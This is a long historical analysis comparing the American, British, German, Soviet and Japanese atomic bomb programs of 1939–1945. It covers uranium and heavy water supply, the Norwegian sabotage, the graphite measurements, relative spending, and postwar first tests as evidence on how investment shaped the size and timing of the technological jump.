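The war is enough to explain the slow progress in 1941 and 1942. When the MAUD report arrived, German troops were approaching Moscow, and a bomb that would take years to build was no help. Even Kurchatov doubted that he should leave war work for something that might not be ready in time. The strain of the war continued to slow him after Stalingrad. In *Note of I.Kurchatov for M. Pervukhin, 'About Necessity to Demobilize V.M. Kelman'* (1943), he asked for the release of one talented physicist, a junior lieutenant in Uzbekistan, to help a professor who had no research staff, but the army kept Kelman until December 1945.

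This explanation is much weaker for the spring of 1945. The Soviet Union had won the war in Europe and was about to move half a million troops to the Far East, so it could have assigned more than 400 people to work on uranium.

Distrust may explain some of the later hesitation. Carnegie Quarterly quotes a KGB officer who wrote that Beria suspected from the beginning that the enemy was trying to lure the Soviet Union into "huge expenditures of resources and effort" on work with no future. This is one officer's recollection, and it fits the first year better than the last. Beria took charge of the project in December 1944, which he would have been less likely to do if he still thought it was a trick, though he may have wanted control of it either way.

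A lack of ore limited the program throughout. Zhang writes that it held back the design and construction of piles for a long time. No sum of money could have given Kurchatov 100 tons of uranium in 1943, but the shortage came partly from low priority. The government knew of deposits in Central Asia and had not developed them. Holloway notes that once uranium became a priority, Soviet prospectors found as much as the program needed.

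Holloway's broader explanation, that Stalin, Beria and Molotov did not understand how much the bomb would matter, fits the evidence best. Moscow had the MAUD report for almost a year before it ordered any research, and for almost four years before it ordered a factory. Shortly before the test in New Mexico, Beria received a report that the Americans would explode a plutonium bomb in July with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT, and Stalin probably saw it too. As in Japan, an estimate on paper was not enough to prompt a large program, and the Soviet effort remained small until the destruction of Hiroshima.

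### The order of August 20, 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945). It created a Special Committee of nine under Beria, with Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa as its scientists, to supervise everything from geological surveys to the production of a bomb. A new First Main Directorate would run the laboratories and factories. Its head, Boris Vannikov, gave up his post as minister of munitions to take the job.

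The order gave the program the kind of authority that Groves had held since 1942. The Special Committee would decide how much money, labor and material the Directorate needed, and the state planning agency would have to provide them. No other organization could interfere in the work or ask about it without permission. Beria had ten days to propose which institutes and factories to take over, and he also had to organize more spying on the uranium industry abroad.

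The committee's duties included exploiting uranium deposits in Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and other countries. According to Holloway, the Soviet government did not yet know where it would get the uranium for a bomb.

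## Uranium ore and heavy water, 1939 to 1945: who controlled the materials

Soviet officials began planning an atomic industry in August 1945 without knowing where they would get the uranium. During the war, the US Army had sometimes received ore faster than its contractors could refine it. Uranium therefore looks like a chokepoint, a material so scarce that whoever holds it can slow everyone else. Heavy water looks like another, because Germany depended on a single plant in Norway, which the Allies attacked repeatedly.

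A lack of uranium delayed the Soviet program, and a lack of heavy water probably kept Germany from getting an experimental pile to work. But of the five powers, only Japan seems to have lacked access to enough uranium for even one bomb.

### Where the ore was

Before the war, companies mined uranium ore mainly for the radium in it, which doctors used against cancer and manufacturers used in luminous paint. The uranium itself mostly went into colored glass and ceramics. The oldest important mine was at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia, which Germany took over before the war. Einstein told Roosevelt in a 1939 letter that Germany had stopped selling Czech uranium. Canada had a mine at Great Bear Lake, near the Arctic Circle. On the Colorado Plateau, companies dug up low-grade ore for its vanadium, a metal used in steel, and left the uranium in waste heaps.

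The best ore by far came from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo. It could contain 65 percent uranium oxide, while 0.03 percent was good for most mines. The mine's owner, the Belgian company Union Minière, had closed it in 1937 because the company already had enough ore to last 30 years.

Chenoweth (1997), in *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau*, gives the Army's purchases up to January 1, 1947.

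| Source | Uranium oxide (metric tons) | Share | Cost per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 6,335 | 74% | $1.39 |
| Colorado Plateau | 1,224 | 14% | $0.77 |
| Canada | 1,031 | 12% | $2.23 |

These figures exclude about 7 percent of the total, some of which was captured in Europe. Colorado's uranium was the cheapest, even though the ore was poor, because companies had already mined and crushed the ore for vanadium. The three sources together cost about $26 million, a little over 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1946.

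Ore from the Congo probably saved the Americans months, perhaps more, but they could have found enough uranium in North America. The National Park Service's *Staten Island Warehouse* probably goes too far in suggesting that they could not have made the bombs they dropped on Japan without Congo ore. By Ord's figures, a uranium bomb took about 10 tons of natural uranium and the plutonium program about 500. Colorado and Canada supplied about 1,900 tons between them, though some of this came after the war. The three Hanford piles alone needed 600 tons by the end of February 1945, and North American mines might not have delivered that much in time.

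### How the Congo ore reached the Army

On a visit to London in May 1939, Edgar Sengier, the director of Union Minière, learned from Sir Henry Tizard that his uranium ore could mean catastrophe for both their countries if an enemy got hold of it. Tizard, a government adviser, gave this warning although he thought a bomb very unlikely. The British government then bought one ton of the ore.

Sengier moved to New York that autumn. He feared that Germany might take over the Congo, so in the second half of 1940 he had about 1,200 tons of ore shipped to a warehouse on Staten Island. It sat there for nearly two years in steel drums plainly labeled as uranium ore.

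In early 1942 State Department officials asked Sengier about cobalt. He tried to interest them in uranium instead, but they knew nothing about the bomb project and ignored the suggestion. In July the scientists running the project saw no immediate need for more than the 60 tons they had ordered from Canada. A month later they discovered that a dealer wanted to send 500 tons of Sengier's ore to Canada for refining, which meant that the ore they were paying to bring from the Arctic might have been coming from Staten Island.

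Vannevar Bush asked the Army to control uranium exports. On September 18, the day after General Groves took charge of the project, Kenneth Nichols went to Sengier's office, where the two men wrote an eight-sentence agreement on a legal pad. The Army would buy all the uranium ore on Staten Island and have first claim to another 3,000 tons in the Congo.

That winter and spring, ships brought about 400 tons a month from Africa in barrels marked "Special Cobalt". About 200 tons were lost when a German submarine sank one ship and another sank in an accident, but enough arrived that the Army had to store much of the ore. Because of Sengier, the project did not have to wait for a flooded mine to reopen, which he later estimated would take 18 to 20 months.

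### Buying up the rest of the world's supply

Groves also wanted to know who else could get uranium. In 1943 a subsidiary of the chemical company Union Carbide began surveying the world's deposits for him. According to Chenoweth, its staff went through about 67,000 volumes and sent geologists to more than 20 countries under the pretense of looking for other metals. Even in their secret reports on Colorado, the geologists were not allowed to use the word "uranium".

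In June 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust, chaired by Groves, to buy uranium and thorium, another possible source of atomic energy. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Manhattan Project put tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account to keep the purchases hidden from Congress.

The Trust's most important deal was with Belgium. Paul-Henri Spaak set out its terms in September 1944 in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs to the American Ambassador*. Union Minière would supply ore containing about 1,560 metric tons of uranium oxide, and the American and British governments would help it get the equipment to reopen the Shinkolobwe mine. The two governments would also have first refusal on all Congo uranium until ten years after the contract was completed. In return, Belgium would share in any commercial use of energy from the uranium.

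Britain was a partner in the Trust, but during the war the uranium went to American weapons. According to the State Department's atomic energy files, officials recognized that this would leave Britain without a reserve.

The Trust kept buying after Japan surrendered. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, from December 1945, the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits. It was trying to secure all of Portugal's uranium and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years, which would leave nothing there for anyone else to mine.

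### What the rivals had

Germany had enough uranium ore for a serious pile program, but it never built the industry to process it. When it overran Belgium in May 1940, it captured more than 1,000 tons of uranium concentrate, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues, which is comparable to what Sengier shipped to Staten Island. Popp and colleagues cite a figure of 13.7 metric tons for the uranium metal that German industry made during the whole war. Enrico Fermi's first pile in Chicago used about 40 tons of uranium metal and oxide, and the X-10 pile at Oak Ridge held about 100 tons.

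The Soviet Union had talented physicists but almost no uranium. Before the war, Igor Kurchatov sent young colleagues to buy uranium compounds from photographic shops in Leningrad, according to *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998). In May 1945 his laboratory still had only seven tons of uranium oxide. Its first pile would need 46 tons of uranium, and its first plutonium production pile would need 150.

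American and Soviet teams raced to collect Germany's remaining uranium. The Americans removed about 1,200 tons of ore, most of the German stock, from a salt mine near Stassfurt, which was about to become part of the Soviet zone. They also bombed a uranium factory at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, to keep it from the Soviets.

Kurchatov's laboratory had fewer than 100 scientists and sent nearly 40 of them to Germany. They found almost 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide at Oranienburg despite the bombing. Yuli Khariton and another physicist learned that more was stored in a town called Neustadt. Germany had about 20 towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone, but the physicists found the right one and recovered more than 100 tons.

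The Americans had taken most of the uranium, but the little they missed was enough for a first pile.

Japan was much worse off, with at most about a ton of uranium in all its territory. The Army looked for ore at home, in Korea and in occupied Southeast Asia, and asked Germany for some. In the spring of 1945 the German submarine U-234 set out for Japan carrying 560 kilograms of uranium oxide. Germany surrendered while the submarine was still in the Atlantic, and its captain gave it up to the US Navy in May. Its arrival would have made no difference to Japan's chances, because the oxide contained only about 3.4 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly a fifteenth of what went into Little Boy, and Japan had no way to separate it.

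### Why Germany relied on heavy water

A reactor fueled with natural uranium needs a moderator that absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite was much easier to get than heavy water, but German scientists concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons.

The best-known evidence came from Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg. Their January 1941 report, *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit*, covered neutrons passing through a sphere of the purest graphite that German industry made in large quantities. They then burned some of the graphite and measured how many neutrons its ash absorbed. Assuming that the ash held all the impurities, they attributed the rest of the absorption to carbon itself.

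Bothe and Jensen measured pure carbon's chance of absorption at 7.5 millibarns. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3, and a colleague had calculated that a pile could not work above 7.8. Bothe concluded that even carbon made by the best methods was hardly usable.

After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for steering Germany away from graphite, and in 1967 Heisenberg said that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled Bothe's experiment. Many histories repeated the story of Bothe's mistake, and in his 2020 survey of wartime piles Reed still described the result as an error with profound consequences.

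*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2025) reworks the experiment with modern data. Both the Germans and the Americans had used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which made all their absorption figures too high. By the corrected figures, German graphite was still much worse than the American kinds.

| Material | Wartime figure (millibarns) | Corrected figure |
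|---|---|---|
| German graphite, Bothe and Jensen | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite (AGX) | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Speer graphite, tested in Chicago in May 1942 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Graphite made for Fermi's first working pile | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | 7.5 in Germany, 4.9 in America | 3.2 |

Boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, was the main cause of the German result. Some of it escapes when graphite burns, so that part was missing from the ash. Fermi tried the same test in the same month and was puzzled by the same missing absorption. Leo Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but a physicist at the company that had measured the graphite's impurities disagreed. Air gaps cannot explain the German result. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 percent of air between the blocks would have more than doubled the absorption.

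The Americans solved the problem by finding better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42 they learned that Speer, a small Pennsylvania company, was making graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke, a solid left over from oil refining. The government then took over the production capacity of a much larger manufacturer, National Carbon, to make enough for Fermi. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940 and relied increasingly on coke from coal, which its steel industry also needed.

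Popp and colleagues go too far in accepting this defense and calling Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct". Bothe was right that his graphite was unsuitable, but he was wrong about carbon itself, and his mistake implied that purer graphite would not help much.

His mistake probably did not decide the matter. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron within months, and the Army's review of February 1942 acknowledged his finding. The Army thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. According to Waltham, however, German scientists had worked out ways to refine the graphite further, but the Army would not pay for trials.

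Park and colleagues make a convincing case that Germany could not have bought suitable graphite ready-made, but they have less evidence that a determined effort to produce it would have failed. American manufacturers had also told Szilard that removing the boron would take more research than they wanted to do, and they changed their minds because of the government's money and authority. German officials never made that kind of effort, so nobody found out what their industry could have done.

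### The attacks on the Norwegian plant

The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro was the only large producer of heavy water. Its plant at Vemork, near Rjukan, used cheap hydroelectric power to split water into hydrogen and oxygen for making fertilizer, and heavy water was a by-product.

France obtained heavy water from Norsk Hydro before Germany did. In March 1940 a French intelligence officer, Jacques Allier, persuaded the Norwegian company to hand over its whole stock of 185 kilograms. He booked seats on two flights to mislead German agents. German aircraft forced down the plane to Amsterdam, but Allier and the heavy water were on the one to Scotland. When France fell that summer, scientists took the heavy water to Britain on a coal ship. It later went to Canada for the Anglo-Canadian reactor project.

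Germany invaded Norway in April 1940 and forced Norsk Hydro to expand production. The table combines Waltham's dates with production rates from Popp and colleagues.

| Date | What happened | Effect on heavy water |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Germany took over the plant | Output was about 10 kg a month and later reached 180 kg at best |
| November 1942 | A British commando raid failed before reaching the plant | None |
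| February 28, 1943 | Norwegian saboteurs blew up the heavy water equipment | Germany lost 500 kg, but the plant was soon working again |
| November 16, 1943 | American bombers attacked | The equipment suffered little damage, but Germany decided to move the heavy water |
| February 20, 1944 | Saboteurs sank the ferry carrying the last shipment | Supplies from Norway ended |

The saboteurs of February 1943 killed nobody. The bombing nine months later killed many civilians and damaged the equipment much less, but it led Germany to give up on the plant. The sinking of the ferry also killed local people.

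Germany's last pile, at Haigerloch, helps show what these attacks achieved. Modern simulations indicate that it would have needed at least 3,390 liters of heavy water to sustain a chain reaction, and it had about 1,400. The missing 2,000 liters was about a year's output at Norway's best rate. The pile also needed more than twice as many uranium cubes as it had, but German industry had made enough metal for those. If the Norwegian plant had kept running at full speed, Germany could well have had a working experimental pile before the war ended.

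Even without the attacks on its heavy water supply, Germany would not have had a bomb. A pile as small as Germany's would have made far too little plutonium, and the German Army had given up its uranium research a year before the first successful sabotage. The attacks delayed German reactor research, but the Allies could not be sure at the time that Germany had no bomb program.

### How the Allies made their own heavy water

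The Allies had almost no heavy water in 1942 either. That year the American government agreed to pay for a plant at Trail, in British Columbia, where a mining company already made hydrogen for fertilizer. According to Waltham, the plant cost $2.8 million. DuPont built three more in the United States. By late 1945 the four plants had made more than 30,000 kilograms, over 20 times the amount in Germany's last pile.

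The Americans had made more heavy water as insurance against a graphite failure than Germany ever had for its main approach.

Germany could have tried to do the same, and at the end of 1941 Paul Harteck and a colleague proposed building a heavy water plant at home. The Army preferred Norway because it was cheaper, and Norsk Hydro never received any payment for its heavy water. When Germany finally tried to build its own plant, arguments with the chemical company I. G. Farben over prices and patents delayed the work. Allied bombers could also have reached any German plant. Norway was a chokepoint for Germany largely because the Army relied on it to save money.

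The Soviet Union had only two or three kilograms of heavy water in early 1943 and got about one more from the United States, so Kurchatov chose graphite instead for his first pile. Uranium was harder to do without, because every route to a bomb began with it.

### How long could control of uranium last?

In December 1945, Groves summarized the Trust's survey of world supplies for the committee that oversaw the Trust. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust to the Chairman of the Combined Policy Committee* (Groves, 1945), he estimated that the Trust's member nations controlled 97 percent of the uranium from countries then producing it. He thought only the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden had the resources and industry to challenge them in the near future. He also thought Soviet ore was far inferior and would probably stay out of reach unless the Soviet government completely disregarded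 the cost.

The same letter gave good reasons to doubt that the advantage would last. Groves wrote that total control of the world's uranium was impossible. He expected that in ten years or more, large low-grade deposits would matter if cost was no object. The Trust's nations held only 35 percent of those deposits, and the Soviet Union and Argentina held the rest. Ord also considers low-grade ore too common for anyone to control in the long run.

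Groves told the committee that using the Soviet deposits would take a revolution in extraction methods. But his own project had already bought more than 1,200 tons of uranium oxide from low-grade ore in Colorado, and paid less per pound for it than for oxide from the Congo. The Soviet deposits may have been poorer or harder to work, but the Colorado purchases should have made him more cautious about assuming that only rich ore was useful.

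Stalin's order of August 20 had also met his condition about cost before he wrote the letter. Soviet prospectors later found uranium deposits in the Soviet Union, and mines in Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany supplied more ore.

Groves assumed in his estimates that an atomic program needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Soviet search teams had found about 200 tons of uranium oxide in Germany several months earlier.

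## The five programs compared in August 1945

By the end of July 1945 only two atomic programs were still running. The Americans, working with British scientists, had just tested a bomb, and Igor Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow still had no working pile. American troops had captured the last German pile in April, and the Japanese Army and Navy had given up their atomic work in May and July. The table gives each country's position in mid-August, apart from Stalin's order of August 20.

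| | United States | Britain | Germany | Soviet Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state support | March 1939 | 1939, one ton of ore; a committee from 1940 | 1939 | 1939; again from September 1942 | April 1941 |
| Full commitment | Late 1942 | None; joined the Americans in August 1943 | None | August 20, 1945 | None |
| Money | $1.83 billion | about £1 million in 1942–43 | about 10 million marks | 4 million rubles for the laboratory in 1944 | 600,000 yen for the Navy project in 1943 |
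| In dollars | $1.83 billion | $4 million | $2–4 million | $750,000 | $140,000; perhaps $5 million for all Japanese work |
| Peak staff | 125,310 | No total; about 70 on the diffusion prototypes | Under 100 | About 100 in the laboratory, at most about 1,000 in all | A small core; 100 at most |
| Main apparatus | Three enrichment plants, three production piles | Four prototype diffusion units | Heavy water test piles | One cyclotron | One separating column |
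| Fissile material | Uranium for one bomb, plutonium for three | None at home | None | Traces of plutonium | None |
| Furthest point | Three explosions | Sound bomb theory and a share in the American work | A pile close to sustaining itself | Stolen bomb plans, no pile | Six failed enrichment runs |

The US Navy provided the earliest money, giving Columbia University $1,500 in March 1939 to measure how graphite absorbs neutrons. Reed calls this grant the first installment on nearly $2 billion. Paying first gave the Americans little advantage because they did so little over the next two years.

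The staff figures are the least reliable part of the table. Ord writes that Japan quickly reached about 100 researchers, but that figure seems to include Yoshio Nishina's whole laboratory, where only a handful of people worked on uranium.

Germany looks much stronger if one counts experiments. Reed found about 90 piles built in six countries by the end of 1946, some 60 of them American and 20 German. He counts a graphite column with no uranium in it and a 250-megawatt production pile at Hanford as one pile each. *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*, an article from the German broadcaster DW, reports that Werner Heisenberg could have built the first nuclear reactor if he had had 50 percent more uranium. It would have been the first only in Germany, since Enrico Fermi's reactor had run in Chicago more than two years earlier.

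### Converting the money

The British conversion is the most reliable, because the pound was fixed at about four dollars and the two allies traded with each other throughout the war. There was no working market for exchanging dollars with marks or yen once the countries were at war, and the Soviet government set the ruble's official rate with little regard to prices. The last column below compares each sum with American spending over the same period.

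| Program and period | Sum | Rate | In dollars | American spending as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1942–43 | about £1 million | $4 to the pound | $4 million | about 90 |
| Britain, late 1941 to August 1945, if spending stayed level | about £2 million | $4 to the pound | $8 million | about 230 |
| Germany, 1939–45 | 10 million marks | 2.5 to 5 marks to the dollar | $2–4 million | about 460 to 920 |
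| Kurchatov's laboratory, 1944 | 4 million rubles | 5.3 rubles to the dollar | $750,000 | about 1,200 |
| Japanese Navy, 1943 | 600,000 yen | about 4.3 yen to the dollar | $140,000 | about 2,500 |
| All Japanese work | — | — | almost $5 million | about 400 |

The Soviet and Japanese Navy multiples are probably too high for each country's whole effort. If the Soviet ministries that supplied uranium and graphite spent five times as much as the laboratory, the Soviet multiple would fall to about 200. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts the Japanese Navy's early funding at less than $80,000. If that figure refers to the same grant, the museum must have used a rate of at least 7.5 yen to the dollar.

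Popp and colleagues add to the confusion about Germany by saying that its whole budget roughly equaled the cost of electricity for the Y-12 enrichment plant, which was nearly $8 million up to September 1945. At their own exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, the German budget of 10 million marks was only $4 million, about half the power bill.

Their comparison works better as a measure of the burden on each economy. By their figures, the German economy in 1940 was 44 percent the size of the American one, so spending $4 million in Germany was as much of a burden as spending about $9 million in the United States. Measured this way, the United States spent about 200 times as much as Germany, or 400 times at the less favorable exchange rate. The American program cost about 0.8 percent of a year's output, and the German one between 0.002 and 0.004 percent.

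The British, Japanese and Soviet economies were each roughly a fifth to a third the size of the American one. As a share of its economy, the United States spent about 30 times as much as Britain in 1942 and 1943, some 80 times as much as Japan if the $5 million figure is right, and more than 200 times as much as the Soviet Union spent on Kurchatov's laboratory. Britain made the second-largest effort for its size in those two years, though still a tiny one.

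Labor can be compared without an exchange rate. Fewer than 100 Germans working from September 1939 to April 1945 would have contributed at most about 560 person-years, compared with about 220,000 in the United States, a ratio of at least 390. No plausible currency conversion brings spending by any of the other four programs within a factor of ten of American spending, so uncertainty about exchange rates affects how the smaller programs rank but has little bearing on explaining the American one.

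### Which causes fit

Ord describes the five programs as something of a natural experiment, which allows a simple test. If a country had an advantage and still built no plants, that advantage was not enough by itself.

| Possible cause | United States | Britain | Germany | Soviet Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An economy that could pay | Yes | Yes, at a high cost to other war work | Yes, for plutonium | Doubtful before 1945 | Doubtful |
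| Good nuclear physicists | Yes, many | Yes | Yes, despite heavy losses | Yes | Yes, but few |
| A correct idea of the bomb | From mid-1941 | From March 1940 | Never worked out on paper | By 1941 | Only in Kyoto |
| Enough uranium | Yes | Yes, through allies | Yes | Not before 1945 | No |
| Safety from attack | Yes | Only in Canada | For the first years | Only far from the front | Until 1944 |
| A decision to build plants | 1942 | No | No | August 1945 | No |

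All five countries had good physicists, so talent alone doesn't explain their different results. The scale of each country's physics research may have mattered more. In 1939 the United States had nine cyclotrons, while Britain and Japan had two each. But Britain produced a sound bomb theory within a year and Japan's better-supported project never did, so equipment doesn't explain much either. DW stresses the scientists Germany lost to persecution and the draft. That loss is hard to treat as a separate cause, because many of those scientists strengthened the British and American programs.

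A correct theory was not enough either. Britain had one first, and Soviet physicists had worked out much of theirs before the German invasion. A correct theory may still have been necessary, since no government built plants without one and the Americans began to expand within months of hearing Britain's argument. This partly supports Popp and colleagues' explanation of the German program, but the Soviet delay after the MAUD report reached Moscow suggests that a good paper might have changed little in Berlin.

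Germany had uranium ore but did not build a bomb, while Stalin ordered an atomic industry despite a lack of ore. Japan had neither the ore nor a decision to build such an industry. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History names both low priority and uranium supply as the main obstacles in Japan, and comparison with the other four programs cannot show which mattered more.

Safety from bombing fits the overall pattern very well, since only the United States had it at home for the whole war. But the dates fit badly, because the German Army decided to withdraw in December 1941 and, by Reed's account, the physics institute in Berlin did not begin moving south until the summer of 1943. Bombing made it much harder for Germany to reverse that decision later.

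The remaining explanations are the decision to build plants and the money spent, and the comparison cannot separate them. A government that decides to build plants spends a lot, and large spending is the main evidence that it decided. Formal priority without factories achieved very little. Ord rates the commitment of Germany, Britain, Japan and eventually the Soviet Union as "moderate", and the Japanese Army obtained only one separating column even with top priority. From late 1942, the American decision came with control over labor, steel and contractors.

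A more basic problem is that the table cannot show which of the six advantages were necessary, because the United States had all six and was the only country to succeed. The programs were also not independent of one another. Britain stopped largely because the Americans were already building a bomb, and the Americans had sped up largely because of Britain.

The Soviet Union had much the same physicists, theory and economy on August 20, 1945, as on August 5, but its government's decision about the bomb had changed completely. This before-and-after comparison is better evidence for the importance of the decision than the contrast between the United States and Japan, which differed in almost everything. It is still imperfect, because Hiroshima had just proved that the bomb worked, which made the decision easier to make, and the end of the war was about to free workers and materials, which made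 it easier to carry out.

Most likely, Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union lacked only commitment, while Japan lacked several requirements. But some governments could commit more easily than others. Roosevelt, unlike Churchill, could approve the plants without giving up any other major weapon.

### Was it a race?

The British and Americans thought they were racing Germany, but they made little effort to find out whether Germany was competing. Ord finds this puzzling, given how hard they worked to sabotage Germany's supply of heavy water.

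Published German papers offered some good clues to how little Germany seemed to be doing. In November 1941 the German physicist Fritz Houtermans published a paper on the energy needed to separate isotopes. Klaus Fuchs, then working for the British, reported that nobody seemed to have applied the calculations to a large plant, although he warned that the paper might have been published to mislead. In August 1942 he and Rudolf Peierls surveyed about six months of German papers and found mostly work of minor importance. Fuchs was also a Soviet spy and was telling Moscow about the extent of Britain's work.

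General Groves set up a serious intelligence effort only in 1943. In November 1944, Alsos, the mission he sent into Europe, captured papers in Strasbourg that listed the addresses and telephone numbers of the main German uranium institutes.

Yamazaki writes that British and American military and political leaders had learned by January 1944 that the German effort was small, and kept this from their scientists for fear of hurting morale. That would fit Robert Oppenheimer's warning two months later that a reassuring German paper might be a deception. "Learned" may be too strong, because Alsos kept searching for another year. But about four fifths of the wartime money was still unspent at the start of January 1944. If the leaders even strongly suspected by then that the German effort was small, fear of a German bomb helps explain why the Americans began, but much less why they went on to spend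 so much. Popp and colleagues attribute the later spending to momentum, arguing that by 1944 the project had become too large and costly for anyone to consider stopping it.

Japan worried the Allies far less. The Americans intercepted July 1943 messages in which Tokyo asked Berlin about ore from Joachimsthal, and an Anglo-American report of November 1944 concluded that Japan could produce at most a ton of uranium oxide a year.

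The Germans and Japanese knew even less about the Americans. The contractor that built Y-12 interviewed some 400,000 people for construction jobs, and German intelligence apparently noticed nothing. The Japanese Navy's experts had ruled out an American bomb during the war.

Only the Soviet government had a clear view of the leading program. Ord dates its first atomic spying to 1940, against Germany, but its successes soon came from spying on Britain and America. It also openly asked Washington for reactor materials under the wartime aid program, including a kilogram of purified uranium. The Americans sent uranium that they had deliberately left impure. When Heisenberg published a book on cosmic rays during the war, Soviet scientists concluded from it that Germany was not working on a bomb.

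The Allies raced Germany after it had dropped out, and the Soviet Union, the one government that could see their work, did not try to catch up until they had finished. This was hardly a race in the sense of several teams building toward the same goal, but the people who started the American program believed they were in one, which is enough for that belief to have affected their decisions.

### How many real competitors there were

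The count depends on whether a competitor is a country doing research or one building the plants for a bomb.

| Date | State-supported fission research | Building bomb plants, or seriously considering it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1939 | United States, Britain, France, Germany, Soviet Union | None |
| End of 1942 | United States, Britain, Germany, Soviet Union, Japan | United States; Britain was considering it |
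| July 1945 | United States with Britain, Soviet Union | United States with Britain |
| End of August 1945 | United States with Britain, Soviet Union | United States with Britain, Soviet Union |

The first row includes the Soviet Union because Ord dates its official program from 1939, a year before the Academy of Sciences set up its Uranium Commission. France also belongs in that row because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris built six test piles between March 1939 and January 1940 and filed a patent outlining a bomb in May 1939. Some of the patent's design ideas were sound, although the bomb relied on slowing the neutrons. The German invasion took France off the list before Japan's Army commissioned its project.

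No two enemy countries were building plants for a bomb at the same time during the war. Five countries could have competed in 1939, but none was actually competing. At the end of 1942 there were at most two competitors, and they were allies. The British and American programs in effect merged in August 1943, which left one program until Stalin signed his order.

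## After 1945: did investment set the size of the jump or only its date?

In the 19 years after the New Mexico test, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China also tested atomic bombs. Most of their programs took longer than the American one, and at least one cost much less. These programs are the closest available substitute for rerunning the Manhattan Project with a different investment.

If investment set only the date, the energy in uranium and plutonium determined how far the first bomb would surpass TNT, and money determined how soon someone would have it. A later, slower or cheaper program should then have produced much the same weapon in a later year. If investment also set the size, a slower or poorer program should have produced a weaker first bomb, or a series of devices that climbed gradually from slightly better than TNT to thousands of times better. A third possibility is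 that money could raise or lower the first bomb's power, but only within limits set by physics.

### The first tests of five countries

| Country | First test | Yield (kilotons) | Commitment to test | Cost or workforce | Help from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 16, 1945 | 21 to 25 | Under 3 years | $1.83 billion; 125,310 people at the peak | British theory and scientists |
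| Soviet Union | August 29, 1949 | about 22 | 4 years | Hundreds of thousands of people | The stolen design of Fat Man |
| Britain | October 3, 1952 | about 25 | Under 6 years | £100 million | Scientists back from Los Alamos |
| France | February 13, 1960 | 60 to 70 | about 5 years | — | Published physics; some scientists had worked in wartime Canada |
| China | October 16, 1964 | about 22 | Almost 10 years | about $4 billion in 1957 prices | Soviet help with enrichment until 1960 |

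The dates span 19 years, but the strongest of these explosions was only about three times as powerful as the weakest. Weight matters too, because the jump is in energy per kilogram. The Soviet bomb weighed about as much as Fat Man and released about as much energy per kilogram. China's device reportedly weighed only about a ton and a half, so it would have released roughly 14,000 times as much energy as its own weight in TNT, compared with about 4,300 times for Fat Man. As the date hypothesis predicts, countries that built their first bomb later did not build a weaker one.

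But these were not five independent experiments. Ord dates Klaus Fuchs's very detailed account of the implosion bomb to October 1945, two months after Stalin ordered an atomic industry. Soviet scientists also compared two releases of Henry Smyth's official American account. The first had a sentence on reactor poisoning, which had stopped the first Hanford pile. The Americans cut that sentence from the second release, and the Soviets realized from the omission that the problem was important.

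Britain's program drew on some of the same people. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, explains that Congress banned the sharing of nuclear information in August 1946, even with allies. But British scientists, including Fuchs, were already coming home from the Manhattan Project with what they knew. Fuchs therefore contributed to the American, Soviet and British bombs, so their similar yields are not surprising.

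France and China had less direct help with design, but they knew that a bomb would work and roughly how powerful it would be. Smyth's account also covered enrichment, reactors and plutonium, though not implosion. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, an article on American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, points out that after 1945 nobody could deny that nuclear weapons were a real threat. A government with that knowledge could aim for a full-strength bomb from the start and had little reason to test a weak one just to check that the idea worked.

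The later programs also varied less in investment than their dates suggest. In a review of *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, David Holloway writes that hundreds of thousands of people worked at the Soviet sites in the late 1940s, including building workers, many of them prisoners. That is more than the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. The Soviet program therefore provides little evidence of what a small investment would have achieved.

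Britain is a better test. It spent £100 million, or about $400 million at the 1947 exchange rate. That was between a fifth and a quarter of the American wartime cost, and the British bomb was at least as powerful as Fat Man. Much of the saving came from avoiding the duplication in the American program. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost $464 million to the end of 1945, so Britain paid nearly as much for its plutonium bomb as the Americans had paid for theirs. The Americans had spent the rest of their money on enrichment, a second kind of bomb and insurance against failure.

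Britain showed that a country could spend far less than the United States and produce an equally powerful explosion, once it knew what to build. The later tests cannot show what a poorly funded program would have built first if no other country had already made a bomb.

### A jump of 7,000 years

AI Impacts got its figure of about 7,000 years by assuming that explosives had been improving by a constant percentage each year. Black powder, which the group dates to about the year 800, had 0.55 times the power of TNT by weight, and hexanitrobenzene, 1,142 years later, had 1.8 times. That is an improvement of about 0.1 percent a year, or a doubling every 670 years.

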